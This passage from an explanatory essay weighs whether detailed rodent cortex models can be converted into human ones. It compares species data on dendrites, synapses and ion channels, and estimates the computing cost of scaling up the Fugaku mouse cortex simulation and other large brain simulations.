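$$E = -\sum_i \frac{l_i}{L}\log\frac{l_i}{L}$$

where *l<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between *t<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>*, and *L* is the sum of all the *l<sub>i</sub>*. A neuron with many branches of similar length scores high. If every length grows by the factor *α*, so does *L*, and *α* cancels out. An enlarged mouse neuron is therefore exactly as complex as it was before.

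When the group doubled the size of the mouse cells, it counted fewer touches between pairs, which it attributed to the wider gaps between branches. It then built a hybrid network with human layer thickness, neuron densities and axons, but with mouse dendrites stretched to the human total length. The simplex counts for pyramidal cells stayed close to those of the mouse. The counts for interneurons rose well above the mouse level, so density accounts for much of the increase in those cells.

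The hybrid network is roughly what "a few parameter changes" would produce, and it also had the advantage of human axons. Its failure is the best evidence against the strong claim, at least for pyramidal cells, although the small pool of mouse cells may have contributed to the failure.

The study still gives defenders of Blue Brain some support. Once the group had human cell shapes and densities, it built both networks with the same method and needed no new principle for the human one. The project had predicted in its FAQ that the process would carry over to other brains. The group has also put its data online, so anyone who wants to build human layers 2 and 3 can now start from several hundred traced cells. The slow data collection needed to get from a rodent model to a human one is partly done, at least for cell shapes.

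### How much dendrite fits in a cubic millimetre

Kanari and colleagues also report that a cubic millimetre of cortex holds about the same total length of dendrite in both species, 1,340 metres in humans and 1,240 in mice. If so, human neurons have grown just enough to fill the extra space between them. But these figures don't agree with the group's other measurements. Multiplying neuron density by dendrite length per cell gives

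$$25{,}700 \times 11.6\ \text{mm} \approx 298\ \text{m} \qquad\qquad 137{,}600 \times 5.5\ \text{mm} \approx 757\ \text{m}$$

for human and mouse respectively, so the mouse would have two and a half times as much. This treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell. Interneurons have less dendrite. For one common type, Wilbers, Galakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling*, measured a median of 3.5 millimetres in humans and 2.1 in mice. Using those lengths for all interneurons lowers the totals to about 236 and 701 metres and makes the gap wider.

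The two sets of figures differ because Kanari and colleagues calculated theirs from synapse counts instead of adding up the lengths of dendrites. They divided the number of synapses in a cubic millimetre by the number of synapses on each micrometre of dendrite, which is 1.18 billion divided by 0.88 for humans and 2.66 billion divided by 2.15 for mice. These inputs come from separate studies, published twenty years apart, and don't agree well with the group's other numbers. If 1.18 billion synapses were divided among the human neurons in the same volume, each neuron would have about 46,000, three times the 15,000 that the group used to arrive at its 4%. The mouse count implies about 19,000 per neuron, compared with the 12,000 the group used.

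Using the 15,000 and 12,000 figures instead gives dendrite totals of about 440 metres for humans and 770 for mice. The mouse total then agrees with the simple multiplication, but the human total is still somewhat high, perhaps because slicing cuts off more of a large cell and because dendrites from deeper cells pass through these layers. The equal totals probably result from mismatched sources.

None of this affects the simplex counts, since the program built the networks directly from densities and shapes. But some basic human numbers are clearly uncertain. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a 2025 review by Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, gives another estimate, 20,000 to 30,000 excitatory synapses on a human pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3, against about 10,000 in rodents. Someone building a human model would have to pick one of these values, and the choice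 could double the input to every cell.

### What random pruning leaves out

Deleting connections at random treats all touches alike, so it can show what the cells' shapes make possible but not whether real neurons prefer some partners to others, or whether their preferences differ between species. Electron microscopy can reveal these preferences. Loomba, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, mapped about 1.6 million synapses in small samples from mice, one macaque and two people. The human tissue came from tumour operations, so it hadn't been exposed to the years of medication that epilepsy patients have often taken.

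Interneurons were about 2.5 times as common in the human and macaque samples as in the mouse, yet pyramidal cells received little or no more inhibition. The extra interneurons were mostly of a bipolar type that preferentially contacts other interneurons, and this preference was stronger in humans than in mice. Together, the two changes produced a network between interneurons about ten times as large as the mouse's. Loomba and colleagues attribute the similar level of pyramidal cell inhibition across species to a change in the probability that an axon connects to a given kind of cell.

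That is a change in the wiring rules, which random pruning cannot produce. In Kanari and colleagues' human network, an interneuron receives connections from 95 other interneurons on average, compared with 28 in the mouse network. This slightly more than threefold increase comes only from the numbers, positions and shapes of the cells. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, but the simulated increase looks much too small. Blue Brain had already found that its touch-and-prune method failed for two selective classes of interneuron in rodents. A human version would need its own corrections for interneurons, and with only two people sampled, it is hard to say how much they should vary between people.

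Experience also affects which touches become synapses. *Uncovering the Basis of Human Connectome Complexity* (Barros Zulaica, Egas Santander and Kanari, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, again found that human cell shapes lead to more complex wiring than rodent ones. It then compared ways of choosing synapses from the available touches. The choice that best matched measured wiring was compatible with Hebbian learning, in which connections between cells that are active together grow stronger. So even the general statistics of cortical wiring seem to partly reflect learning, and a model with the right species data but no history of learning would lack this effect.

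### Electrical differences between single cells

A detailed model also needs ion channels, which behave differently in human and rodent cells. According to a review by Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the voltages at which sodium channels open and shut down are 6 and 9 millivolts higher in human pyramidal cells than in mouse ones. For potassium channels, the shifts are 5 and 12 millivolts. Human sodium channels also recover faster after a spike. When cells fired 200 spikes at 70 per second, the last spike rose at 75% of the speed of the first in human cells, compared with 56% in rodent cells.

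In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the rates at which channel gates open and close should reflect these differences. Blue Brain's search program adjusted channel densities. A modeller who kept the rodent rates and refitted only the densities might well get realistic human spikes, but some of the densities would be wrong because they would be compensating for the wrong rates.

Human and rodent cell membranes may also differ. One study put the capacitance of human cells in layers 2 and 3 at about 0.5 microfarads per square centimetre, half the usual rodent value, which would let their voltage change faster. Tore and colleagues treat this finding as unconfirmed. Even if it holds, halving the capacitance throughout a simulation would be a mistake, because human cells in layer 5 have passive electrical properties much like those of rodents. Differences in h-channels, which affect how a cell responds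 to slow rhythms, also seem to depend on the layer. Eichler and colleagues report that human cells in layers 2 and 3 have more of these channels than mouse cells do, while Tore and colleagues, drawing on a comparison of layer 5 cells, report a lower density in humans. A single correction factor for h-channels therefore couldn't work in both places.

Other electrical differences follow from shape and need no extra data. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, explain several of them with one ratio,

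$$\rho = \frac{G_{\text{dendrite}}}{G_{\text{soma}}}$$

which compares how easily current flows into the dendrites with how easily it flows into the cell body (the soma). With the same membrane properties assumed for both species, *ρ* came to 40.2 for a human cell and 19.6 for a mouse cell. A large *ρ* means that voltage differences between the cell body and the dendrites even out quickly, so the voltage at the cell body can change faster. As a result, human spikes start more steeply and can follow faster changes in the input. Signals from synapses also travel about 30% faster along human dendrites, at 0.9 metres per second against 0.7 in rats, which partly makes up for the longer distances. A model with accurate human shapes would reproduce much of this automatically.

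Synapses are a bigger difference. Many excitatory synapses contain NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only if the cell's voltage is already raised, because magnesium ions block them at rest. Modellers describe the unblocked fraction as

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + n\,[\text{Mg}^{2+}]\,e^{-\gamma V}}$$

where *V* is the voltage, [Mg²⁺] the magnesium concentration and *n* a constant. The factor *γ* sets how steeply the receptors respond to voltage. If enough neighbouring synapses are active at once, the rising voltage opens more receptors, which raises the voltage further, and the branch produces a local NMDA spike. Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018), in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, modelled six human cells and found strong synapses with a steep response to voltage. Shapira and colleagues report that such a cell can support about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat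 cell. The steepness is still in dispute, and other researchers in the field cite a 2022 study by Testa-Silva and colleagues as evidence against it.

### Copying a neuron with an artificial network

*Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared human neurons with those of one other mammal, the rat. The news site PsyPost covered the research in July 2026 in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026), which reported that individual human brain cells have much greater computational power than those of other mammals. An earlier version of the paper, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes the method in detail.

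The idea of measuring a neuron by how many layers an artificial neural network needs to reproduce it goes back to Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They trained networks to predict the spikes of a detailed model neuron from its synaptic input. A pyramidal cell required five to eight layers, mostly because of its NMDA receptors. As *Functional Connectome* (2022) summarises the result, the best copy of a rat layer 5 cell had seven hidden layers, but one was enough when the NMDA receptors were removed.

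Aizenbud and colleagues turned the test around. They kept the artificial network the same, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how badly it copied each neuron. They used 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells, three from each of four levels of the cortex (layers 2 and 3 counted as one). Each model cell received random input in 12,000 runs of ten seconds, at rates that made it fire about once a second. The group scored the copy by its AUC, the probability that the network rates a millisecond with a real spike as likelier to contain one than a millisecond without. A perfect copy has an AUC of 1. The complexity index is then

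$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{2}$$

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

The human cells scored 0.3803 on average and the rat cells 0.2244. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the group's data page, lists all 24 scores, and the lowest human score, 0.3146, is above the highest rat score, 0.2510. The gap is widest in layers 2 and 3, where human cells average twice the rat score, compared with about one and a half times in layer 5. The most complex cells are in layer 5 in rats and in layers 2 and 3 in humans. With three cells per level, these layer differences are suggestive at best, but they again count against a single conversion factor for the whole cortex.

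The index is easy to overinterpret. Its average scores correspond to an AUC of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network copied both very well, with roughly twice the error on the human ones. The university's press release, Steigman (2026), *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, fairly describes a single human neuron as equivalent to a deep neural network, but Beniaguev and colleagues had already shown the same for a rat neuron. Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge that the scores also depend on the choice of artificial network, though the ranking of the cells stayed much the same when they tried others.

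For the strong claim, the most interesting experiment was swapping synapses between species. With rat synapses on every cell, human-shaped cells still scored higher than rat-shaped ones, but by less. With human synapses, rat-shaped cells became significantly more complex. Giving the synapses only human steepness or only human strength made little difference, so the effect requires both. Of 58 features of shape, the total surface area of the dendrites best predicted the scores, explaining 74% of their variation.

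This is the comparison's most favourable evidence for "a few parameter changes". Giving a mouse cell human synapses changes only a short list of numbers, and enlarging the cell also increases its surface area. A big mouse cell with human synapses might score quite close to a human one, although Aizenbud and colleagues did not test this. Size evidently matters more to what a single cell can compute than to how cells connect in Kanari and colleagues' networks. But the numbers for human synapses came from Eyal and colleagues' work on human tissue, and nobody could have worked them out from a rodent.

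The human cell models in this test also had some rodent properties. All 24 models used the usual rodent value for membrane capacitance. Their voltage-gated sodium and potassium channels followed a 2011 model of rat layer 5 cells and were absent from the dendrites. The index therefore leaves out nearly all the channel and membrane differences that Tore and colleagues describe. Including them could widen or narrow the gap between the species.

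### What mouse and human cortex share

The case for adapting rodent models to humans rests on extensive evidence that the two cortices have the same kinds of parts. Loomba and colleagues note that ion channels, patterns of gene activity and basic types of neuron are largely the same in both. Neuroscientists had therefore assumed that the circuits were similar too, and in several respects they are. Pyramidal cells in the two species have kept almost the same balance of excitation and inhibition through some 100 million years of separate evolution. By Loomba and colleagues' count, each cell receives only about 15,000 synapses in humans, compared with 12,000 in mice, although the human cortex has about a thousand times as many neurons.

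Rodents and humans also appear to have similar local inhibitory circuits. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* cites several studies that found similar types of interneuron in both species, with comparable patterns of local connection. This is consistent with the tenfold larger interneuron network, because both species can have the same kinds of circuit even if one kind is far more common in humans.

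Some of the rules for synapses also hold across species. Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues (2022), in *Local connectivity and synaptic dynamics in mouse and human neocortex*, studied how synapses change in strength over short bursts of activity. In both mouse and human cortex, the behaviour of an excitatory synapse depends mainly on the type of cell that receives the signal, while the behaviour of an inhibitory synapse depends partly on the type of cell that sends the signal. A modeller can therefore assign synaptic behaviour by cell type instead of measuring every pair. Eichler and colleagues likewise conclude that the core principles of synaptic function are the same in both species, and that a single excitatory connection produces a voltage change of fairly similar size.

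The values in those rules often differ between humans and rodents. Human synapses between pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 weaken during rapid firing and recover within half a second, while rodent ones may strengthen or weaken and take longer to recover. Tore and colleagues report that a human pyramidal cell's connection to a fast-spiking interneuron has about four times as many neurotransmitter release sites as a rat's. A modeller could keep the equations and the list of connection types from a rodent model, but would have to measure many of the values again.

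Rodent models lack a few human cell types. Eichler and colleagues describe five types of excitatory neuron, distinguished by gene activity, in layers 2 and 3 of human temporal cortex. The same layers in mice usually have three. The additional types lie deep in layer 3 and send axons to distant parts of the brain. A rodent model has no direct counterparts to these cells that one could adjust.

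## The whole mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer

The Blue Brain Project started with rodents mainly because data were lacking and no computer could run a detailed simulation of a human brain. Computing power is now a much smaller obstacle. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov of the institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the two teams behind it. The institute puts the neuron count at almost ten million, while the title of the research paper, by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues, gives 9 million. Either figure is close to the number in a real mouse neocortex and at least twice the number in Blue Brain's largest rat model.

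### Cells and connections

The cell models come from the Allen Cell Types Database, the institute's public collection of data on single neurons. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each simulated neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), the cells have 15 kinds of ion channel, two more than Blue Brain used in 2015, and their internal calcium level changes as current flows.

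This is enough to make it a low-abstraction model, but most of the electrical detail lies around the cell body. Yamazaki's group ran the simulation with a program they wrote called Neulite. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the cells it accepts have dendrites with shapes traced from real neurons, but their main ion channels sit around the cell body, and a simple artificial axon replaces the real one. Signals therefore spread through the dendrites more or less passively, whereas real dendrites have channels of their own and can fire local sodium spikes or hold a raised voltage for a while. Makarov and colleagues (2024) note that these effects depend largely on how the channels and the branch shapes interact.

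The synapses are simpler still. Neulite offers a single synapse model, in which the current after each incoming spike follows the difference between two exponentials:

$$I(t) = \bar g\,k\left(e^{-t/\tau_{\text{decay}}} - e^{-t/\tau_{\text{rise}}}\right)(V - E)$$

Here *t* is the time since the spike arrived, and the two time constants set how quickly the conductance rises and fades. The peak conductance is *ḡ*, and the constant *k* scales the rest of the expression to peak at 1. *V* and *E* have the same meaning as in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation. The conductance doesn't depend on the voltage, so the model has no magnesium block, and a branch can't produce an NMDA spike.

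This omission is serious for a human version, because strong, steeply responding NMDA synapses account for a good part of the difference in complexity that Aizenbud and colleagues found between human and rat neurons. Human neurons in this simulator would keep their larger shapes but lack these synaptic properties.

The data on long-range connections come from the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which maps the links between regions of the mouse brain. A modeller writes rules for which populations of cells connect to which, and the software places the synapses on the dendrites at random within those rules. Blue Brain's program instead derived connections from the places where branches touched, so new cell shapes automatically produced new wiring. If someone put human cell shapes into the Fugaku model, it would still have mouse wiring until they also supplied human rules. Good human rules for long-range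 connections would be hard to get. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had to estimate these connections from MRI scans for a simplified model of the whole human brain.

The model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, a quarter of the 12,000 that a mouse pyramidal cell receives. The gap may be smaller if each synapse in the model represents a whole connection between two neurons, since Kanari and colleagues estimated that a mouse cell has 3,750 partners.

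### How the run worked

The simulation ran on 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes, each a small computer with 48 processor cores. Each node averaged about 62 neurons and 178,000 synapses, or little more than one neuron per core. Feng and colleagues report that the team used MPI, a message-passing system, to split the network among the nodes, and OpenMP to split each node's share among its cores. Within each core, vector instructions applied the same calculation to several numbers at once.

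The nodes also have to exchange data on which neurons have fired. The team used a standard operation called all-gather, in which every process sends a list of its neurons' spikes to all the others. This is simple and works well at mouse scale, but each node receives many spikes that have no effect on its own neurons.

Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in the mouse cortex. Arkhipov called this impressive because even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation performed about 7 quadrillion calculations per second, less than 2% of the 442 quadrillion that GeekWire gives as the whole machine's speed. That low percentage is consistent with the view of Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, that memory and the links between nodes now limit simulations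 of mammal brains more than processing power does.

### What the simulated cortex lacks

Arkhipov said the model has no plasticity, so it cannot learn. It also lacks neuromodulators, the chemical signals that change the state of large parts of the brain, and its sensory input is not very detailed. He said that fixing each of these limitations would require far more data than anyone has, although researchers could now try approximations in the working simulation.

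Even with the missing data, the simulation could not yet receive realistic sensory input, because Neulite accepts only a constant current and not the pattern of spikes that a moving whisker or a flash of light would cause. The simulation also leaves out the roughly 60 million neurons in the mouse brain outside the cortex, and it has no body to control.

It is unclear how closely the simulated cortex's activity resembles that of a real mouse. The Allen Institute shows the simulation in a resting state, but its announcement reports no comparison with recordings from live animals. On his Allen Institute page, Arkhipov describes the main aim of his research as building models that reproduce recordings from anaesthetised and awake mice and make testable predictions. He told GeekWire that the Fugaku work was about technical feasibility, and that running a model on a supercomputer "does not mean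 that such a model is complete or accurate".

ScienceAlert reports that the team has already used the model to study how brain waves synchronise and how the two hemispheres interact. Until someone checks these results in mice, they apply only to the model.

Someone who wanted to convert a rodent model into a human one would therefore have to choose between a model of the whole cortex and one with more evidence behind it. The Fugaku model covers the whole cortex, but there is little evidence that it behaves like a real one. Isbister and colleagues recreated five published experiments with Blue Brain's last model, which covers only part of the cortex.

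### The computing cost of a human neocortex

Very little in the software is specific to mice. Neulite reads files that describe the cells and their connections, and it solves the same equations whatever animal the data came from. The strong claim would be nearly right if "a few changes" referred to program code. But the files would need to contain human data, and running the simulation would take far more computing.

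The human neocortex has about 16 billion neurons, or roughly 1,800 times as many as the simulation. Suppose that the running time grows in proportion and that the machine stays the same. One second of human activity would then take

$$32\ \text{s} \times \frac{16 \times 10^{9}}{9 \times 10^{6}} \approx 57{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 16\ \text{hours}$$

Scaling by synapses instead of neurons gives a higher estimate. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, puts the human cerebral cortex at 100 trillion connections, about 3,800 times the 26 billion in the mouse simulation, so simulating one second would take 34 hours. The two estimates nearly agree once the larger size of human neurons is included. A human pyramidal cell has about twice as much dendrite as a mouse cell, so it needs about twice as many compartments of the same length, which raises the neuron-based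 ratio from 1,800 to about 3,750.

| What the cost is assumed to follow | Times the mouse run | Machine time for one second |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 billion neurons (lowest average count) | 1,130 | 10 hours |
| 16 billion neurons | 1,780 | 16 hours |
| 21 billion neurons (highest average count) | 2,330 | 21 hours |
| 16 billion neurons with twice the dendrite | 3,750 | 33 hours |
| 100 trillion synapses | 3,850 | 34 hours |
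| 164 trillion synapses (Zanichelli and colleagues) | 6,310 | 56 hours |

At 34 hours of computing per simulated second, a minute of activity would take the machine 12 weeks. That might be acceptable for studying how a seizure starts, but this speed rules out simulating a cortex that learns from experience, because a year of simulated life would take more than 120,000 years.

The human model probably doesn't fit in Fugaku's memory, although all of this assumes that it does. Arkhipov thinks the full machine could hold a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons at this level of detail. By that measure, a human neocortex would need the memory of about 2.7 Fugakus, or 3.5 using GeekWire's figure of 21 billion neurons for the human cortex. The real requirement may be higher, because most neurons in a primate brain are tiny cells in the cerebellum that need fewer compartments and synapses than cortical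 neurons do. Still, the model would need a few large machines rather than thousands.

A human simulation would need thousands of machines only if it had to match the mouse run's speed, which would take between 260 million and 560 million nodes. The all-gather method would also break down at that size, because each node would still update 62 neurons but would receive the spikes of 16 billion. Adding nodes would eventually stop helping. A human version would need a better way to send spikes only to the nodes that use them.

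Several things could reduce the computing resources needed. The mouse run had barely one neuron per core, so Fugaku's nodes probably spent much of it exchanging spikes or waiting for one another. A bigger model would give each node more useful work per exchange. The synapse estimate may also be too high if each synapse in the mouse model represents the whole connection between two neurons. A human pyramidal cell has roughly 3,750 partners, which makes 60 trillion connections for 16 billion cells, or 2,300 times the number in the mouse run. Modellers could also cut each cell from hundreds of compartments to a handful, though they would lose much of the detail that made the model worth converting.

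A more biologically realistic simulation would need more computing resources. NMDA receptors and ion channels along the dendrites would add equations for every synapse and compartment. Plasticity would probably be the most demanding addition, because the program would have to store and update the strength of each of 100 trillion synapses, and memory is already scarce.

A faster computer may not shorten the simulation in proportion to its peak speed, because the mouse run used only 2% of Fugaku's. China's LineShine supercomputer has 22,680 nodes, each with a peak speed of about 120 trillion calculations per second, which makes its total peak speed roughly six times Fugaku's. If the run time fell by the same factor, simulating one second of human cortical activity would take just under 6 hours instead of 34. It could take much longer if the new machine mainly adds peak speed.

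### What the team says about a human version

Arkhipov said in the Allen Institute's announcement that the long-term goal is to build whole-brain models, "eventually even human models", but gave no date. He told GeekWire that detailed simulations of larger brains may be possible sooner than people had expected, but that making them biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

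In May 2026 the Allen Institute said human brain emulation was "likely a few decades away". It expects the task to need something like an entire data centre and unprecedented funding. Even then, scientists might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the chemicals they release. These estimates are for emulating all 86 billion neurons, a much stricter goal than repeating the Fugaku run with human cells. A group willing to guess the missing data could run a rough simulation of the human neocortex for a few seconds much earlier, perhaps as soon as it had enough computer memory.

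Nobody has mapped the full wiring of even a mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that doing so would now take about five years and $100 million. Such a map would let modellers replace the Fugaku model's statistically generated connections with real ones, but it would not show how a human cortex is wired.

Yamazaki is already working on the step to humans. One of the grants behind the Fugaku simulation pays for methods of scaling the structure of local brain circuits, with the stated purpose of building a "human digital brain" from the bottom up. His University of Electro-Communications profile lists the project as running from September 2024 to March 2030. Funding ends then, and the project's title describes scaling methods rather than a finished brain. If those methods can predict human circuits from animal ones, a model would need less human data, which is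 the most promising route to something like the strong claim. The money comes from a brain science programme run by AMED, Japan's medical research funding agency. According to AMED's overview of the programme, a separate support group handles ethical issues and helps turn the research into practical applications.

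## Simulations with as many neurons as the human brain

At the level of detail used on Fugaku, one second of activity in a human neocortex would take 10 to 56 hours to compute. Point neurons require far less computation, and a few groups have already simulated as many neurons as the human brain has. These simulations are not low-abstraction models, so they do not directly test whether a detailed rodent model could become a human one, but they do show what modellers still lack once they have enough computing power.

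### The cat-scale dispute

In November 2009, a group at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex contains, and ran on 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Each neuron was modeled as a single point that followed simple equations, but the synapses could change with experience.

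Markram, whose Blue Brain Project had started as a joint venture with IBM, sent an angry letter to the company's chief technology officer and copied in journalists. He called the announcement a hoax and wrote that the model cells had no branches or detailed ion channels, and that the result fell short of an ant's brain, let alone a cat's. IBM stood by the work.

Markram was right that a model with as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex isn't equivalent to one. But he assumed that the IBM model most needed neuronal branches and ion channels, and Blue Brain never established whether that was true. Neither group's model could do anything a cat does with its cortex, and some critics of Blue Brain's 2015 rat model thought many of the fine details made no difference to its main predictions.

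In 2012 IBM simulated about 530 billion very simple neurons, well over the number in a human brain, on another Livermore machine. Hardly anyone took this for a human brain, which suggests that we can conclude little from the number of neurons alone.

### A human hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons

Researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany built a much smaller model with more human data. It represents one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million point neurons and 42 billion synapses, according to *Spiking neural networks reach a new level*, an article from EBRAINS, the European research platform that distributes the group's models. The model has about one neuron for every 2,300 in a real hemisphere, but each has a realistic 12,000 synapses.

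The Jülich group represented each area of the hemisphere with a single small circuit. The circuit comes from a 2014 model of the tissue under less than a square millimetre of cortical surface, which relied largely on data from cats and rats. The group adapted the circuit to the human anatomy of each area and connected the areas using data from diffusion imaging, a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water along bundles of axons.

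Modellers have already converted an animal circuit into a human one, at least for point neurons. The cells had no shapes or ion channels to replace, so the group avoided most of the work a detailed model would need, but it still needed human measurements for every area.

The group compared the model's activity with human data on the firing of single neurons and with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity and shows which areas become active together while a person rests. The model reproduced aspects of both when the connections between areas were strong enough. That strength is a model setting, so the agreement is partly due to tuning. The group also found that the effect of one extra spike spread through the network almost as fast as the physical delays between neurons allow.

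*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) puts the computing time for ten seconds of this activity at about 200 core-hours on a machine with 768 cores. With every core in use, that is roughly 16 minutes, or nearly a hundred times slower than real time. A detailed model of rat touch cortex is slower still, taking about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity. Fitting a model to one person means running it many times with different parameter values, and Bossard and colleagues consider large spiking models poorly suited to that.

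### From 1% to the whole brain

Markus Diesmann, who now leads Jülich's work on large simulations, simulated a network 1% the size of the human brain's on Japan's K computer in 2013. The neurons were connected at random because the aim was to test the computer rather than to learn about the brain. According to Dice Insights' *Supercomputer launches world's largest neuronal network simulation* (2013), Diesmann expected that exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, would make it possible to simulate the whole brain, and he hoped to have them within a decade. His forecast for the hardware was right to within a few years.

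The Digital Brain, a Chinese platform published in 2024, had already reached 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). It divides the brain into cortex, subcortex, brainstem and cerebellum, and gives each part its own kind of local circuit. Its developers adjusted the model's parameters to fit brain scans and reported that its resting activity correlated closely with fMRI signals. This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the fitting was meant to produce it. The model also performed a simple visual task.

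Each GPU has 16 gigabytes of memory, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. That is too little to record each synapse's target neuron, strength and delay at ordinary precision. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, note that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses.

Golosio's group, which includes Diesmann, is preparing to simulate a network about the size of the human cortex. They calculate that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, could hold its 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Tangermann reported that the team had already shown such a network could run on JUPITER, but the largest actual runs Golosio and colleagues describe were on an Italian machine, Leonardo. Those runs used 1,024 GPUs, each with 225,000 neurons and 2.5 billion synapses, for a total of 230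 million neurons, a little over 1% of the target.

For larger networks, they had four processes each build its share without building the rest of the network. This measures how much memory a share needs and how long it takes to build, but no spikes pass between the neurons. The network is only a test load, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population wired at random. The group has a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in the macaque, with 4.1 million neurons.

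### How CerebroSim builds a brain from scans

In September 2026, Feng's group at Sun Yat-sen University in China described CerebroSim, a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells that receive input current from the spikes of other neurons in the model and from random background spikes that stand in for everything the model leaves out.

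The program uses brain scans to place the neurons. It divides the brain into voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, and assigns neurons to each voxel in proportion to its volume of grey matter (the tissue that contains the cell bodies). The cortex has 16 billion neurons in 18,432 voxels, or about 870,000 per voxel. The rest of the brain has 70 billion neurons in only 1,536 voxels, or about 46 million per voxel, so the model is much coarser there.

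Diffusion imaging then sets the connections between voxels. If *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the link that the scan shows between voxels *i* and *j*, the program divides it by the total for voxel *i*:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

The result, *p<sub>ij</sub>*, is the probability that a connection leaving voxel *i* ends in voxel *j*. Diffusion imaging shows the route of a bundle of axons, but not the direction in which they carry signals or which cells they contact at either end. Inside each voxel, the neurons are connected in a standard layered local circuit. The program draws the strength and delay of every synapse from a normal distribution, and neither changes afterwards. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they think too little is known to set its parameters for a whole brain.

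CerebroSim also avoids sending every spike to every node, which would have made the Fugaku method unworkable at human scale. It sends a spike only to the processes that hold one of its targets. The average message is 357 bytes, too small to transmit efficiently, so relay processes bundle messages heading the same way. The program also uses the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. A spike with a long delay can cross the computer network early or late, as long as it arrives before it is due at the target neuron. Compared with the standard operations, this made the whole program 59% to 262% faster.

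The simulation performed 24 quadrillion calculations per second, more than three times as many as the mouse simulation on Fugaku. That is about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used, because most of the work is fetching synapses from memory.

### Synapses that the program regenerates

A program normally keeps a list of synapses in memory, but Feng's group found a way to do without one. A random-number generator in a computer always produces the same sequence when it starts from the same number (the seed). When a neuron fires, CerebroSim can compute a seed from the neuron's identity, the group of connections involved and a few other values. It then uses the seed to regenerate the targets, strengths and delays of that neuron's synapses, and discards them after use.

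For process *i*, the memory needed without this trick grows in proportion to

$$\alpha_i N + E_i$$

where *N* is the number of neurons in the whole model, *α<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of them with at least one target in that process, and *E<sub>i</sub>* is the number of synapses the process would have to store. Regeneration removes *E<sub>i</sub>* and leaves only an index. In a test on 144 nodes with 0.78% of the brain's regions, a compressed index cut memory use to 65% of the usual amount, and regeneration cut it to 22%.

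LineShine has so much memory that the full model may not need the trick. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 of ordinary memory:

$$18{,}432 \times (64 + 512)\ \text{GB} \approx 10.6\ \text{petabytes} \qquad\qquad \frac{10.6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}}{100 \times 10^{12}\ \text{synapses}} \approx 106\ \text{bytes per synapse}$$

The same calculation for the other large runs gives the following, with the 144 terabytes that IBM's group had in 2009.

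| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Memory per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | 16 bytes |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 5 bytes |
| Golosio and colleagues, largest run | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 11,200 | 25 bytes |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | 106 bytes |

A synapse's target, strength and delay fit easily into 16 bytes. The neurons and the index need memory too, but CerebroSim's whole-brain model also ran on 4,608 nodes, which together have only 27 bytes per synapse. The full run therefore had about four times the memory it needed. A computer that already exists could run a point-neuron model of the human brain in which every synapse has its own stored strength, and could probably let that strength change with learning.

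The two whole-brain models have few synapses per neuron. This is partly realistic, because the small cells of the cerebellum bring the average down. But Zanichelli's group estimates that the neocortex alone has 164 trillion synapses, which is more than CerebroSim has in total.

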